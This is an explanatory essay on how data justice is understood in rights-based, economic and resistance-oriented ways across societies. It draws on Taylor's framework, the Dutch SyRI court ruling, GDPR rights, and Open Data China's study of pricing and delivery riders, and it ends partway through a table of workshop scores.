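# Data Justice in Different Political Settings: Rights-Based, Economic and Resistance-Oriented Understandings

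## What data justice means and the claim that it varies between societies

Data justice is fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated as a result of the data they produce. Linnet Taylor, a researcher in data ethics, law and policy at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, proposed this definition in 2017. Researchers have since applied the idea in settings as different as policing in Iran, Indigenous farming in Africa and relief work after the earthquake in Nepal. Data justice is part of a wider discussion of datafication, the turning of more and more of social life into data that states, companies and others can store, analyse and act on.

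The definition leaves a good deal open. Suppose a company's app tracks couriers' phones, sets delivery times by predicting how long each trip should take, and docks the pay of couriers who arrive late. A rights lawyer would object that the company monitors people without valid consent and penalises them by a calculation they can neither see nor contest. A courier would complain of unpaid waiting and impossible targets, and a customer would complain that the delivery fee rises whenever the app predicts she will pay it. Now suppose the couriers ride through the territory of an Indigenous people, which a colonial government once surveyed without asking them. Members of that people might object to the mapping itself, because outsiders are once again recording their roads, place names and movements, and keeping the record abroad under outsiders' rules.

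The lawyer has a rights-based understanding of data justice, in which justice means respecting and enforcing human rights and data-protection rights. The courier and the customer have an economic understanding, which concerns prices, working conditions and how income from data is shared. The community has a resistance-oriented, or emancipatory, understanding, in which justice means opposing or reforming systems of control run by states or companies. *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a guide for software developers, suggested that a society's political climate partly explains which understanding prevails there.

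### From information justice to data justice

The academic concept grew partly out of a debate about open data, the movement to publish government records for anyone to use. In 2014 Jeffrey Johnson argued that open data needed a theory of "information justice", because whoever designs a dataset decides what counts as a record. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives an example. In the 1990s the Indian government began to digitise and publish land records, hoping to protect citizens against corrupt officials. The new system left out the claims of the lowest classes, who lost historic tenancies to groups better able to document their claims. The database could not easily search the unstructured papers that supported rival claims, and its designers had assumed individual owners in a region where communities held some land in common. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022),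 in *Data justice*, describe Johnson's point as one about discipline, in the sense that the way an institution collects and structures data pushes people to fit its norms.

In *Data Justice For Development* (2016), Heeks and Renken considered what data justice means for poorer countries and found three mainstream views. On the instrumental view, justice depends on the purpose for which data is used, and owning or handling data is in itself neither just nor unjust. The procedural view concerns how data is handled, above all whether citizens have consented. The distributive view concerns who has which data, or who enjoys rights of privacy, access, control and representation. These views can conflict. If a phone company releases call records without consent and an aid agency uses them well, the release is unjust on the procedural view but may be acceptable on the instrumental one.

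In a blog post on the paper, Heeks adds that all three pay too little attention to social structure, which partly determines who benefits from data systems in developing countries and who is left out. He and Renken wanted a structural approach as the foundation. According to Leslie and colleagues, they also thought that data justice needs different applications in different contexts, guided by human rights and fundamental freedoms. The idea that data justice varies from place to place is therefore about as old as the field, though in this early form the applications varied while human rights stayed fixed.

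In the same year, Dencik, Hintz and Cable arrived at the term by studying political activism in Britain in *Towards data justice?*. Edward Snowden's leaks of 2013 had exposed mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies, and campaigners had responded mainly with encryption, lawsuits and lobbying for privacy. Between March and June 2015, the researchers interviewed 11 activists from organisations such as Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress and the Muslim Council of Wales, none of whom specialised in digital rights. Most of them were not very surprised by the leaks. Only Greenpeace had changed its communications as a direct result, and most of the others considered the issue one for experts. Some felt that encryption was incompatible with an open mass movement that had nothing to hide.

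Eleven interviews with people found largely through existing contacts cannot establish what British activists in general believed, but they show what a new term was meant to achieve. The researchers used "data justice" to mean the implications of data-driven processes for substantive claims of social and economic justice, so that housing and anti-poverty campaigners would have a reason to care. They also noted that a US consumer group, founded in 2015 under the name Data Justice, already treated big data as a question of economic exploitation of consumers and workers. The economic understanding therefore had an organised American following before most of the academic literature appeared.

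Taylor drew these strands together in a framework in 2017. She describes the problem behind it in an interview, *Global Data Justice* by Taylor, Richterich and Abend (2019). Development scholars welcomed mobile phone data as a way to count people who had no birth certificate, land title or bank account. Surveillance scholars, who worked mostly on rich countries, saw the same kind of data as an instrument of control. Taylor accepts both descriptions, because better counting may be the only way for some people to have their needs met, but it is still surveillance. Her framework has three pillars, each of which pairs an entitlement with a protection.

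The pillar of visibility covers both access to representation and informational privacy. People should be visible when it benefits them or when it is reasonable under the social contract, but not merely because a company wants to extract value from their everyday lives. Engagement with technology includes sharing in the benefits of data and being free to choose or refuse a technology. In Taylor's example, a school or police force should not be able to insist that people write to it through WhatsApp or Facebook, because they cannot choose whether to deal with that institution and their data would circulate among private firms. Non-discrimination includes the ability to challenge bias and measures that prevent discriminatory treatment.

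Taylor sees similar reasoning in a September 2018 judgment of India's Supreme Court. The case was about Aadhaar, the national biometric database, which both businesses and welfare offices had come to rely on. The court held that tying biometric information to SIM cards gravely threatened privacy, liberty and autonomy, and that a legitimate state aim did not justify disproportionate means. Taylor reads this as a dispute about the state's right to make its citizens visible, which lawyers tend to argue in terms of data protection because that is the law available to them.

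All four critics of the delivery app could appeal to her framework. The lawyer would cite informational privacy, the courier and the customer a share in the benefits, and the Indigenous community the freedom to refuse. This breadth helps explain the definition's success, but it also means that no one can tell from the definition alone which complaint to take up first or who should decide.

### Fraser's three questions

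The philosopher Nancy Fraser offers a way to compare complaints that differ this much. Fraser, in *Abnormal Justice*, starts from the observation that people who argue about justice often share a good many assumptions: that the claimants are individual citizens, say, that the subject is the distribution of economic goods, and that the state should put things right. She calls such argument "normal", by analogy with Thomas Kuhn's normal science, in which researchers work within a common framework. In abnormal times the framework is itself in dispute, and she reduces the dispute to three questions:

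1. What is justice about? Some people see unfair distribution where others see a hierarchy of status or political domination.
2. Who counts? The answer might be the citizens of one state, a local community, a region of the world or all human beings.
3. How should people settle disagreements about the "what" and the "who"? They might leave it to powerful states, to a treaty body or to some more democratic procedure.

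The third question concerns the procedure for deciding what a dispute is about and whose interests belong in it. This is broader than whether a given court followed its own rules.

Fraser's example is a dispute over trade. Unions in rich countries, in the name of workers everywhere, try to block imports that fall short of domestic labour and environmental standards. Organisations of workers in poorer countries reply that they cannot yet meet those standards and that the policy is unjust protectionism. A company challenges Canada's labour and environmental laws before an arbitration panel under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and protesters reject the panel's authority. The parties disagree about what is at stake (poverty or democratic self-government, for example), whose interests count and who should decide.

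She thinks this disorder lets people contest wrongs that the old assumptions hid. But she also thinks that overcoming an injustice requires institutions that can provide redress and a fairly stable framework for assessing claims, and that abnormal justice weakens both.

Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero argue that datafication unsettles all three answers. On the "what", a claim about data may concern how it is distributed as a resource, what others infer from it, or how it was generated and given meaning. On the "who", data about one person informs decisions about whole populations, often in another country, so the individual "data subject" in data-protection law covers only some of the people affected. On the "how", it is unclear whether governments and courts are still adequate when technology companies take over functions of government. In *‘Rescuing’ data justice?*, Dencik (2025) has since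 applied Fraser's questions to the policies and campaigns of European governments, companies and civil society, and finds that the dominant responses lean towards individual rights and market solutions rather than collective ones.

In the delivery case, the lawyer and the courier differ mostly over the "what". The lawyer is concerned with the lawful treatment of personal data, and the courier with pay and hours. Both might be content with a domestic court or tribunal. The Indigenous community also disputes the other two answers. It makes its claim as a people, and it may not accept that the courts of the state that took its land should decide whether a people can make such a claim.

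### The Data Justice project

The claim about political climate comes from a project called Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice, which the Alan Turing Institute in London carried out in 2021 and 2022. The International Centre of Expertise in Montréal commissioned it in collaboration with the data governance working group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that fourteen countries and the European Union founded in 2020. The project's publications give their authors' personal opinions, not necessarily those of GPAI or its members.

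The team thought the field was too Western. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, the project's literature review, observe that English-speaking and European academics had defined both the problems of data justice and the acceptable solutions. They also report the criticism that early work focused so heavily on surveillance and the economics of data that it obscured older structures of domination, such as colonialism and racism. They proposed to "relocate" data justice by looking beyond rich countries, tracing data injustice back before the digital era, and giving the experience of affected people weight alongside academic expertise.

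They recruited twelve pilot partners for this from more than 40 applicants. Four were African: AfroLeadership in Cameroon, CIPIT in Kenya, and CIPESA and the Women of Uganda Network (WOUGNET) in Uganda. The Asian partners were the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India, the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, EngageMedia in Indonesia and the Philippines, and Open Data China. The Latin American partners were Gob_Lab in Chile, Internet Bolivia, and ITS Rio in Brazil. The twelfth partner was Digital Natives Academy in Aotearoa New Zealand. Of these countries, only Brazil, India and New Zealand belonged to GPAI at the end of 2020.

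The partners took draft materials to policymakers, developers and members of affected communities and reported back on surveys, interviews and workshops in more than a dozen countries. The team had chosen the partners for their advocacy and activism with local communities as well as their research, so the reports that reached London came through organisations with their own commitments. The project also ran an online survey, and respondents asked for more attention to colonialism and pointed to a tension between individual and collective justice.

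There were to be three guides, one each for policymakers, developers and affected communities. The developers' guide appeared as a consultation draft, with a request for readers' corrections. It revolves around six pillars, which come to the following instructions:

- Power: find out who controls data and by what means, challenge that control where it harms people, and help them to act together.
- Equity: ask before collecting anything whether anyone should collect it at all, and do not describe disadvantaged groups only by what they lack.
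- Access: start from material inequality, and widen access to data, to the capacity for research and to the benefits of both.
- Identity: examine the categories into which data sorts people, and the history behind those categories.
- Participation: bring affected communities into decisions about data early, and on equal terms.
- Knowledge: treat local, practical and lived knowledge as evidence alongside technical expertise.

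The same six headings appear in the Alan Turing Institute's interim report, *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (November 2021). At that stage the team called them provisional and said they came largely from desk research. The partners were therefore commenting on a scheme the London team had drafted, and Digital Natives Academy passed on doubts about whether "pillars" was itself a Western framing.

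Leslie and colleagues hold that data justice is "contextually determined", and they offer the pillars to prompt reflection on existing inequalities of power, not as a definition. Later users have been less cautious. *From Community Network to Community Data* (2025), a paper on data cooperatives in rural areas, presents data justice as revolving around the six pillars.

### The claim and its four parts

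Annex 3 of the developers' guide, which summarises what the partners reported, makes the claim about political climate. It first describes difficulties with the term "data justice", which many respondents had never heard. Urdu has no word for "data", according to the Digital Rights Foundation. Some people took "justice" to mean the work of courts and police. Digital Natives Academy explained that the word can then have unpleasant associations, because officials who claimed to act for justice had used violence against local people.

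Leslie and colleagues go on to the claim itself. How people conceive of data justice and put it into practice, they write, is likely to reflect differences in a society's "needs, values, and cultural and political climate". The passage contains four separate assertions, with different support:

1. Even where people do not equate data justice with the legal system, one cannot assume that they will everywhere understand it "as emancipatory or located in a human rights framework". The guide cites no partner for this sentence, though the remarks about courts and police just before it draw on Digital Natives Academy.
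2. In places with "a tradition of resistance to hegemonic authority", whether of government, business or both, people understand data justice as a move towards "resisting or reforming systems of social control and violence". The guide cites Digital Natives Academy, whose work concerned Māori, and WOUGNET.
3. Where a large share of the population accepts the authority and control of government, business or both, people may view data justice "more narrowly in economic terms", as a matter of consumer rights, labour relations and access to innovation. The guide cites Open Data China alone.
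4. The concept is "contextually bound and plural". For this the guide relies on the work with all the partners together and on its own desk research.

The second assertion is, without qualification, that people in such places understand data justice as resistance, while the third is only that they "may" view it economically. The guide lists political climate among several factors, including needs, values and culture, and does not rank them. In this passage, political climate means how far people in a society trust, accept or can openly oppose the authority of the state and of large companies.

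The conditions in the second and third assertions can also hold in the same country. A tradition of resistance is historical and may belong only to a minority, while acceptance by a large share of the population is a present attitude. If most citizens trust the government but one people has opposed it for generations, both conditions are met, and the passage does not make clear which understanding to expect there.

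The fourth assertion conflates two ideas, plurality and situatedness. A concept is plural if it has several legitimate meanings. It is situated if its meaning depends on the place, history and position of the people who use it. A concept can be plural without being situated. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, identify six distinct conceptions of justice within Western philosophy alone. They apply them to four cases, including COMPAS, the software that American courts have used to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and argue that a different conception would lead to a very different system. Two colleagues in the same office can disagree in this way. Annex 3 goes further by tying the differences to societies and their relation to authority.

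The authors judge the meanings they report as well as describing them. Their phrase "more narrowly" is a judgement about the economic understanding, and it agrees with the criticism of economics-centred work in their literature review. Straight after the third assertion, they consider how the project should respond to such differences. It might "meet audiences where they are" or develop a shared understanding that promotes "an emancipatory and respectful vision" across societies. They close their discussion by recommending both: reflection on the plural character of data justice, and support for the emancipatory aspirations of people who face injustice.

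## Data justice as human rights and data protection

The lawyer in the delivery case has an advantage over the other critics because much of what she wants is already law. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a separate right to the protection of personal data.

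People have human rights because they are human, so a courier who claims one does not have to show that his neighbours sympathise with him or that the government finds his complaint reasonable. A right also places a duty on someone in particular. If the state links the courier's tax and housing records without good reason, it has wronged him. Data-protection law places the duty on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data, and he can ask a court to make that body stop. Someone who complains of exploitation or domination may have suffered just as much, but must often first persuade others that the law should recognise the wrong.

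Dencik adds that human rights give campaigners universal terms that states have already agreed to, even if they keep to them poorly. Campaigners can also tie a vague unease about a data system to a particular right, such as freedom of association or the right to a fair trial. This makes human rights broader than data protection.

The rights-based understanding has supporters outside Europe. CIPESA, the Ugandan pilot partner, consulted 25 people across Africa for its report to the Alan Turing Institute. One of them equated data justice with a human-rights-based approach to data, whose principles included participation, privacy, accountability and letting people identify themselves. Some of those who were unsure of the term "data justice" called it a "Western concept", but they objected to the new term, not to human rights. The respondents were mostly professionals, such as lawyers, regulators,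 academics and activists, so their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

Fraser's three questions have fairly definite answers under this view. Justice is about entitlements that people hold against those with power over their data. Everyone counts, though a state owes its duties mainly to people within its jurisdiction. Courts, data-protection authorities and treaty bodies settle disputes. The second answer is less secure when a foreign company controls the data. CIPESA's respondents pointed out that Meta, Google and Twitter held large amounts of data about Africans, although no local authority licensed or regulated them.

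### SyRI and the Hague court

The best-known victory for this view concerns Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, which the Dutch government used to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The judgment, The Hague District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), describes how it worked:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run a project.
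2. They supplied their files to an agency that linked them and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
3. The agency compared the coded records automatically with a risk model. Each indicator of possible fraud carried points, with more for an improbable one, and a score that reached a preset threshold produced a "potential hit".
4. The agency decoded the hits and passed them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who weeded out false positives and selected the cases worth investigating.
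5. The minister sent the participating bodies a risk report on each selected person or company, and could keep it in a register for two years. Police and prosecutors could also request it.

A risk report was a reason to investigate someone but did not establish fraud. The regulations allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, fines, health insurance and whether a person had to take a civic integration course. The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that the list left out.

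The government had experimented with such methods for years. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, officials used water consumption data to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, pilot projects ran for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis before parliament approved the SyRI law with no meaningful debate. At the hearing, the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Projects had covered areas such as neighbourhoods in Rotterdam and Haarlem. The law required an announcement in the Government Gazette, but it did not require anyone to tell residents individually that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed.

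Civil-society organisations led by the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists sued in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention. Article 8(2) permits a state to interfere with private life only if the interference accords with the law, serves a listed aim and is "necessary in a democratic society".

The court left the first condition undecided. Both sides accepted that the second was met, because fighting fraud served the country's economic wellbeing. The court accepted part of the state's case on necessity. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion. The claimants did not contest these figures, and the court agreed that there was a pressing social need to act. It also rejected the argument that the state had to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

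The state lost on proportionality, which required a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The judges interpreted Article 8 using three principles of EU data-protection law: transparency, the use of data only for specified purposes, and the collection of no more data than those purposes need. The government had kept the risk model and nearly all its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. The court therefore could not verify the government's assurance that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and people who were the subject of a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it. Each agency judged for itself whether its own data was necessary, and no independent body reviewed the full combination of data in advance.

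Secrecy was also decisive in how the court dealt with discrimination. The court saw a risk that SyRI would make connections based on bias, for instance against people of lower socio-economic status or with an immigration background. It did not find that this had happened, but it counted against the state that the law gave nobody a way to check whether the safeguards were adequate.

On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the SyRI provisions were not binding on the four organisations whose claims it admitted, or on the people whose interests they represent. The government did not appeal. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had supported the claimants. In Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), he called the decision a strong precedent for other courts.

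The court accepted that the government's interests were strong enough to justify some interference with privacy, but objected to the missing safeguards. ESCR-Net's case summary, *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020), instead reports that those interests were not strong enough to justify the breach. The court did not strike down the general power of agencies to exchange data, and it refused to order the state to disclose the risk models or to delete everything SyRI had collected. The claimants therefore won without learning how the model had scored anyone, and Parliament remained free to try again with a more open system.

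### What the GDPR gives an individual

The Hague judges used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to interpret the Convention, but did not decide whether SyRI broke the GDPR. The GDPR has applied to companies as well as public bodies since May 2018, so the courier's lawyer would use it first. Three of its rights are particularly useful to her.

The right of access lets the courier ask the company whether it holds data about him, obtain a copy, and learn what the data is for and who receives it. The right to object lets him challenge processing that the company justifies by its own "legitimate interests". The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue, and it must always stop if the processing is for direct marketing. He has no right to object where the company needs the data to perform its contract with him, which is probably how it would justify much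 of the tracking.

Article 22 generally prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them where the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then there must be safeguards, which under a contract or consent include the right to have a human review the decision and to contest it. If the app docks the courier's pay with no human involvement, he has a good argument under Article 22. If a manager reviews the deductions first, the company will say that the decision was not solely automated.

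The same difficulty arose in SyRI, where the claimants argued that the analysts' removal of false positives was not meaningful human intervention. The court accepted that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even if no investigation followed, but it did not rule on whether the decision was automated because it did not need to.

These rights may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The most contentious would alter the definition of personal data, on which all these rights depend. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, by the law firm Noerr, which supports the approach in principle, explains that whether data identifies a person would depend on who holds it. Suppose the delivery company sells coded trip records to a traffic consultancy that cannot match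 the codes to names. Under this definition, the records might be personal data for the company but not for the consultancy, and the courier would then have no right of access or objection against the consultancy.

In February 2026, the EU's two main data-protection bodies gave the package conditional support but firmly opposed parts of it, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*. Later that month, the member states' governments had a first compromise text to negotiate over in the Council of the EU. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop both the new definition and the changes to the structure of Article 22, but the network still wanted the whole package rejected.

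A changed definition then reappeared in the Council's text of June 2026, along with a safeguard for coded data passed to third parties, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Noerr wrote in the same month that mediation had brought no decisive progress. At the end of June 2026, the amendments were still proposals and the existing rights remained in force. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) describes the amendments as clarifying and simplifying the rules while keeping the same level of protection, but a narrower definition of personal data would be hard to reconcile with keeping that level. Rights in a regulation are easier to revise than rights in a human-rights treaty, which an ordinary legislative majority cannot amend.

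### Individuals and groups

Critics of the rights-based view, including Dencik, say that it is limited to individuals. She draws on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that data production can create or deepen social inequality, an injustice that cannot be fully described as an infringement of one person's autonomy. Some socialist critics object to the form of rights itself because they think it presupposes competitive individuals and leaves out how much people depend on one another. Dencik notes that other socialists would accept rights that serve human needs.

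The SyRI case offers some support to the critics. The court dismissed the claims of the two individual claimants because they could not show a concrete connection between their lives and SyRI's data processing. Since SyRI did not notify people individually, even a resident of a targeted district might have struggled to show such a connection.

But the organisations could sue, because Dutch law lets associations and foundations go to court for the interests they exist to promote. The court admitted three of them as defenders of the general interest and a fourth on behalf of psychotherapists' patients. The GDPR also allows non-profit bodies to act for data subjects, so a group can enforce rights that belong to individuals.

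Collective action is less effective against harms to a group as a whole. The claimants argued that if officials search only poor districts, they will find more irregularities there, which confirms the districts' bad reputation and stigmatises even residents with no risk report. The court replied that targeting such districts need not be disproportionate in every case, and it treated bias as a further reason to demand transparency. It also considered the request to delete all the data unsuitable for a class action, because the answer depended on individual circumstances. The individualist objection is therefore fairly strong on what claimants can win, though weak on who can bring a case.

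### Which rights come first

Another objection is that campaigners treat some rights as more important than others. Dencik, citing Alston's 2005 essay on the supervision of the European Social Charter, says that human-rights work tends to neglect social and economic rights. She also cites Jansen's finding, in the doctoral thesis *Data-driven policing* (2022), that European civil society often puts privacy and freedom of expression ahead of structural problems such as racism and poverty. Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas add that digital-rights and human-rights organisations dominate debates on data policy, often at the expense of social-justice and community groups.

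A defender can reply that poverty is already a matter of human rights. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises rights to social security, fair wages and an adequate standard of living. If someone loses her benefits because of a faulty risk score, she can complain about the lost income without presenting it as an invasion of privacy. On this view, the ranking is a habit of campaigners and funders rather than a requirement of human rights.

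The reply is correct but limited, and SyRI shows how persistent the habit is. A welfare system was searching poor districts, and a trade union and the UN's expert on poverty both opposed it. Yet the court decided the case on the right to private life and did not address what the residents of those districts were owed in benefits or income. This is probably because Article 8 binds Dutch judges directly and has decades of case law from the European Court of Human Rights behind it, while social rights are much harder to enforce. Lawyers with one chance to stop a system will choose the right most likely to succeed in court, and each success then strengthens that right.

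### Rights that nobody enforces

The main attraction of this view is enforceability, which is missing in many countries. *Technopolitics of Data Justice* (Citra and Rasidi, 2022) presents the pilot partner EngageMedia's findings on Indonesia and the Philippines. The Philippines has had a Data Privacy Act with clear penalties since 2012, but those responsible for leaks of millions of people's data had gone largely unpunished. In Indonesia, a breach at the online marketplace Tokopedia exposed the data of 91 million users. CIPESA's respondents said that data-protection authorities and laws in several African countries did not prevent discriminatory algorithms, and one said that Uganda's act had come too late to be effective.

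Where the regulator is merely short of money, a good defence of an unenforced law is that enforcement can be improved and that campaigners can cite the broken promise. This defence is weak where the state that owes the duty is also the worst offender, because victims must then rely on institutions that the state may control. Citra and Rasidi report that the state is often the worst offender in both of their countries.

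Civil-society groups in both countries still rank data protection among their highest priorities, which Citra and Rasidi attribute to the countries' authoritarian histories. Filipino activists worried about the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020, which widened the grounds for surveillance, and about the possible use of contact-tracing data to reach voters in the 2022 elections. When a government uses data to find its critics, they need to keep their data from it before they can organise for anything else, including higher wages and land rights.

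This fits poorly with the project's starting point. In its literature review, the Alan Turing Institute criticises earlier work for treating datafication "almost exclusively in terms of data protection, individual rights, privacy, efficiency, and security". Citra and Rasidi use the same words to describe how the Filipino activists in their workshop saw the matter. Because the wording is borrowed, it is hard to know how closely it matches what the activists said. Still, the London team wanted to move beyond an approach that people who faced surveillance apparently found the most useful.

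### Where few people speak of rights

Activists are a minority, and most of EngageMedia's other Indonesian informants did not share their concern. Emir, who was looking for work online in Jakarta (all names are pseudonyms), trusted state institutions to look after his data and thought he had nothing to fear unless he did something like treason. Hansel, a blogger in Papua, where the army is present and the internet sometimes goes dark without explanation, was resigned. He said he would be thankful if the government protected his data well, and if it didn't, that was the level of his government. The researchers interviewed only fifteen people, found through personal referrals, so the interviews show that such attitudes exist but not how common they are.

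Under the rights-based view, a leak wrongs Emir whether or not he minds, and the government still has a duty to Hansel even though he expects little of it. This is a strength in a society that has got used to bad treatment, where a theory based only on people's complaints would identify few wrongs. The view also applies to Ginanjar, a former IT engineer who travelled to his home town to avoid sending a copy of his identity card electronically to the public health insurer. The office told him to send it by WhatsApp. He objected, and almost exactly this practice is unjust under Taylor's framework, but he had no effective way to refuse.

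Courts and regulators, however, mostly wait for someone to bring a case. CIPESA's respondents said that affected communities often could not link a harm, such as a price that varied with their age, to whoever controlled their data. Some disabled people knew that they had unequal access to public services but did not connect this with data. People like these may never bring a case, and a regulator who counts complaints will wrongly conclude that they are satisfied. Consent is no better as evidence that people are satisfied. Emir and his sister Aisha rationed their mobile data so that they could work and study, and would accept tracking in return for a stable connection. A consent form would record their agreement without showing how little choice they had.

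Some people also want things that data-protection law is not designed to provide. Hansel complained that officials in Jakarta treated Papuans as a single group, and he wanted them to record the region's many districts, ethnicities and languages. That would mean collecting more data, whereas most activists want the state to collect as little as possible.

When Dina Anjani, a transgender activist, renewed her driving licence, the officer informally asked whether she would like her gender entry to read "woman", and offered to change it. She got what she wanted without invoking any right. A rights lawyer would want a legal entitlement to the correction, because the next officer might refuse. Citra and Rasidi agree that such concessions are never secure, but they also think that digitisation makes them harder to negotiate. Until the law changes, an online form could leave Dina without a legal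 right to the correction or a sympathetic officer to make it.

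## Data justice as fair treatment of consumers and workers in China

The best-known complaints about data in China resemble those of the courier and the customer in the delivery case. Riders object to deadlines that they can meet only by breaking traffic laws, and customers suspect that apps charge them more than other people for the same thing. Leslie and colleagues based their remark that data justice may take a narrower, economic form on work by Open Data China, a Shanghai social enterprise that works on open data and digital rights. The evidence is in its *Advance Data Justice Research and Practice China Report* (2022).

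### Twelve interviews and two workshops

Feng Gao, the organisation's director, and Liu Jinyi, a researcher there, began with the project's draft guide and Chinese writing on the subject. They were unsure how to translate "justice", because three Chinese words came close, meaning roughly "righteous", "fair" and "impartial". They found only 26 papers in two academic databases that used the phrase "data justice". One scholar, Fu, saw data injustice as much broader than the problems people complained about on platforms. He traced it to existing social inequality, and his examples included data monopolies and the digital divide between city and countryside.

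They then held hour-long interviews with 12 people who made policy, developed data systems, or worked with affected communities. These included professors, an adviser at a state-owned think tank, data scientists and non-profit staff. Half had never heard of data justice, and the others said they did not understand it in depth. The researchers asked each person for three keywords. Eight named equity, six privacy, six the distribution of data and its benefits, and five inclusiveness.

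The interviewees often used "equity" to mean that apps should not charge different customers different prices. They linked privacy with surveillance and the abuse of facial recognition. The researchers mention two common annoyances: spam calls after phone-company employees sold customers' data, and housing compounds that made residents scan their faces to get in.

The pandemic made it hard to gather the 25 workshop participants the project required, so Open Data China ran the workshop twice, with 27 people in five groups. All of them had been to university, 14 had at least a master's degree, and only five had heard the term "data justice" before. The researchers list a journalist, an art student, data analysts and a lawyer among the participants, but mention no delivery riders.

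Open Data China concluded that "general citizens" see data justice as a conflict between large technology platforms and either consumers or gig workers. It added that people worry less about the government's use of data because they tend to trust and rely on the government. The study had only a few dozen participants, most of them highly educated, so its findings cannot be generalized to all citizens. The researchers had also written down much of this conclusion before the first interview, and they presented their early findings at the workshops before the groups discussed any cases.

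The opening exercise avoided that problem because the groups chose their keywords before the presentation. Four of the five groups chose transparency, by which they meant knowing how algorithms work and who is using their data. This concern could apply equally to a ministry or a shopping app.

### Prices that depend on the customer

The Chinese expression for discriminatory pricing translates roughly as using big data to "kill the familiar". *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the practice often targets frequent or repeat customers. An app with data on what a customer usually buys and how rarely she compares prices can charge her more than a newcomer.

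The most famous evidence comes from Sun Jinyun, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. In 2020 he sent more than 20 business students to take rides in five cities at different hours and over different distances. They collected 836 samples, 98.2 per cent of them valid, according to Fudan University School of Management's *Is Ride-hailing Apps really the Better Idea?* (2020). The school's summary stresses that many platforms underestimated fares and waiting times, and does not mention phones.

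People remember the ride-hailing study for its finding about phones. Wu reports in *Researchers took over 800 trips using Chinese ride-hailing apps* that passengers with iPhones were more likely to be recommended roomier cars. On Didi, the largest platform, their discounts averaged 2.07 yuan, compared with 4.12 yuan for other passengers. Open Data China described these results correctly in its literature review, but the version told at the workshops was that a Didi ride on the same route cost significantly more on an iPhone. Passengers do pay more when their discounts are smaller, but average discounts over many different rides are weaker evidence of a price difference than two prices for the same ride. Passengers can also decline a roomier car.

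One workshop group asked whether personalised prices were always bad, since a platform could use them to give poorer people cheap taxi rides. Suppose a ride costs the platform 15 yuan to provide, and one passenger would pay up to 30 yuan and another up to 18. If the platform must charge both the same price, it earns most by charging 30, and the second passenger doesn't take the ride. If it can tell them apart, it can charge them 30 and 17, and both get a ride.

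Now suppose there are ten passengers like the second for every one like the first. The best single price is then 18 yuan, and everyone rides. Personal pricing would only let the platform take another 12 yuan from the richer passenger. The group was therefore right that it matters who benefits, and the fact that two people paid different prices does not show who does.

### Riders against the clock

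The other famous case is food delivery, where a 2020 story about riders "trapped in the algorithm" became one of the most discussed news items in China. Platforms such as Meituan use data on riders' behaviour to predict how long each delivery should take, and then hold riders to that time. According to Open Data China, riders in Chengdu alone committed nearly 10,000 traffic violations in seven months, with 155 casualties. The system can also tighten deadlines if it learns from trips on which riders ran red lights. It will then predict that the next trip can be just as fast, and a rider who stops at the lights will be late.

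Ride-hailing drivers told the Fudan team that they too felt trapped in the system, though the platforms generally raised their incomes. On Didi, a driver who cancelled a ride dropped in the rankings and might need a week of good work to recover. Another platform, Caocao, fined drivers 10 yuan if they did not call the passenger within a minute of receiving an order.

The Caocao rule shows how the interests of consumers and workers can conflict, because a prompt call benefits the passenger but burdens the driver. Chen, a scholar quoted by WUFT (2025), thinks the basic problem is overwork. She does not expect platforms to fix it alone, saying that they are listed companies and tend to squeeze labour costs. Fair treatment of consumers and workers is therefore two demands, and a platform could meet one by neglecting the other. In food delivery, for example, someone has to decide how long customers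 should wait so that riders can stop at red lights.

### What the scores show

Each workshop group gave the six pillars marks from 1 to 5, first for their relevance to China and then for their usability, meaning how feasible it would be to act on them there. The averages were:

| Pillar | Relevance | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Equity | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Knowledge | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Access | 4.0 | 2.6 |
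| Participation | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Identity | 3.8 | 3.0 |

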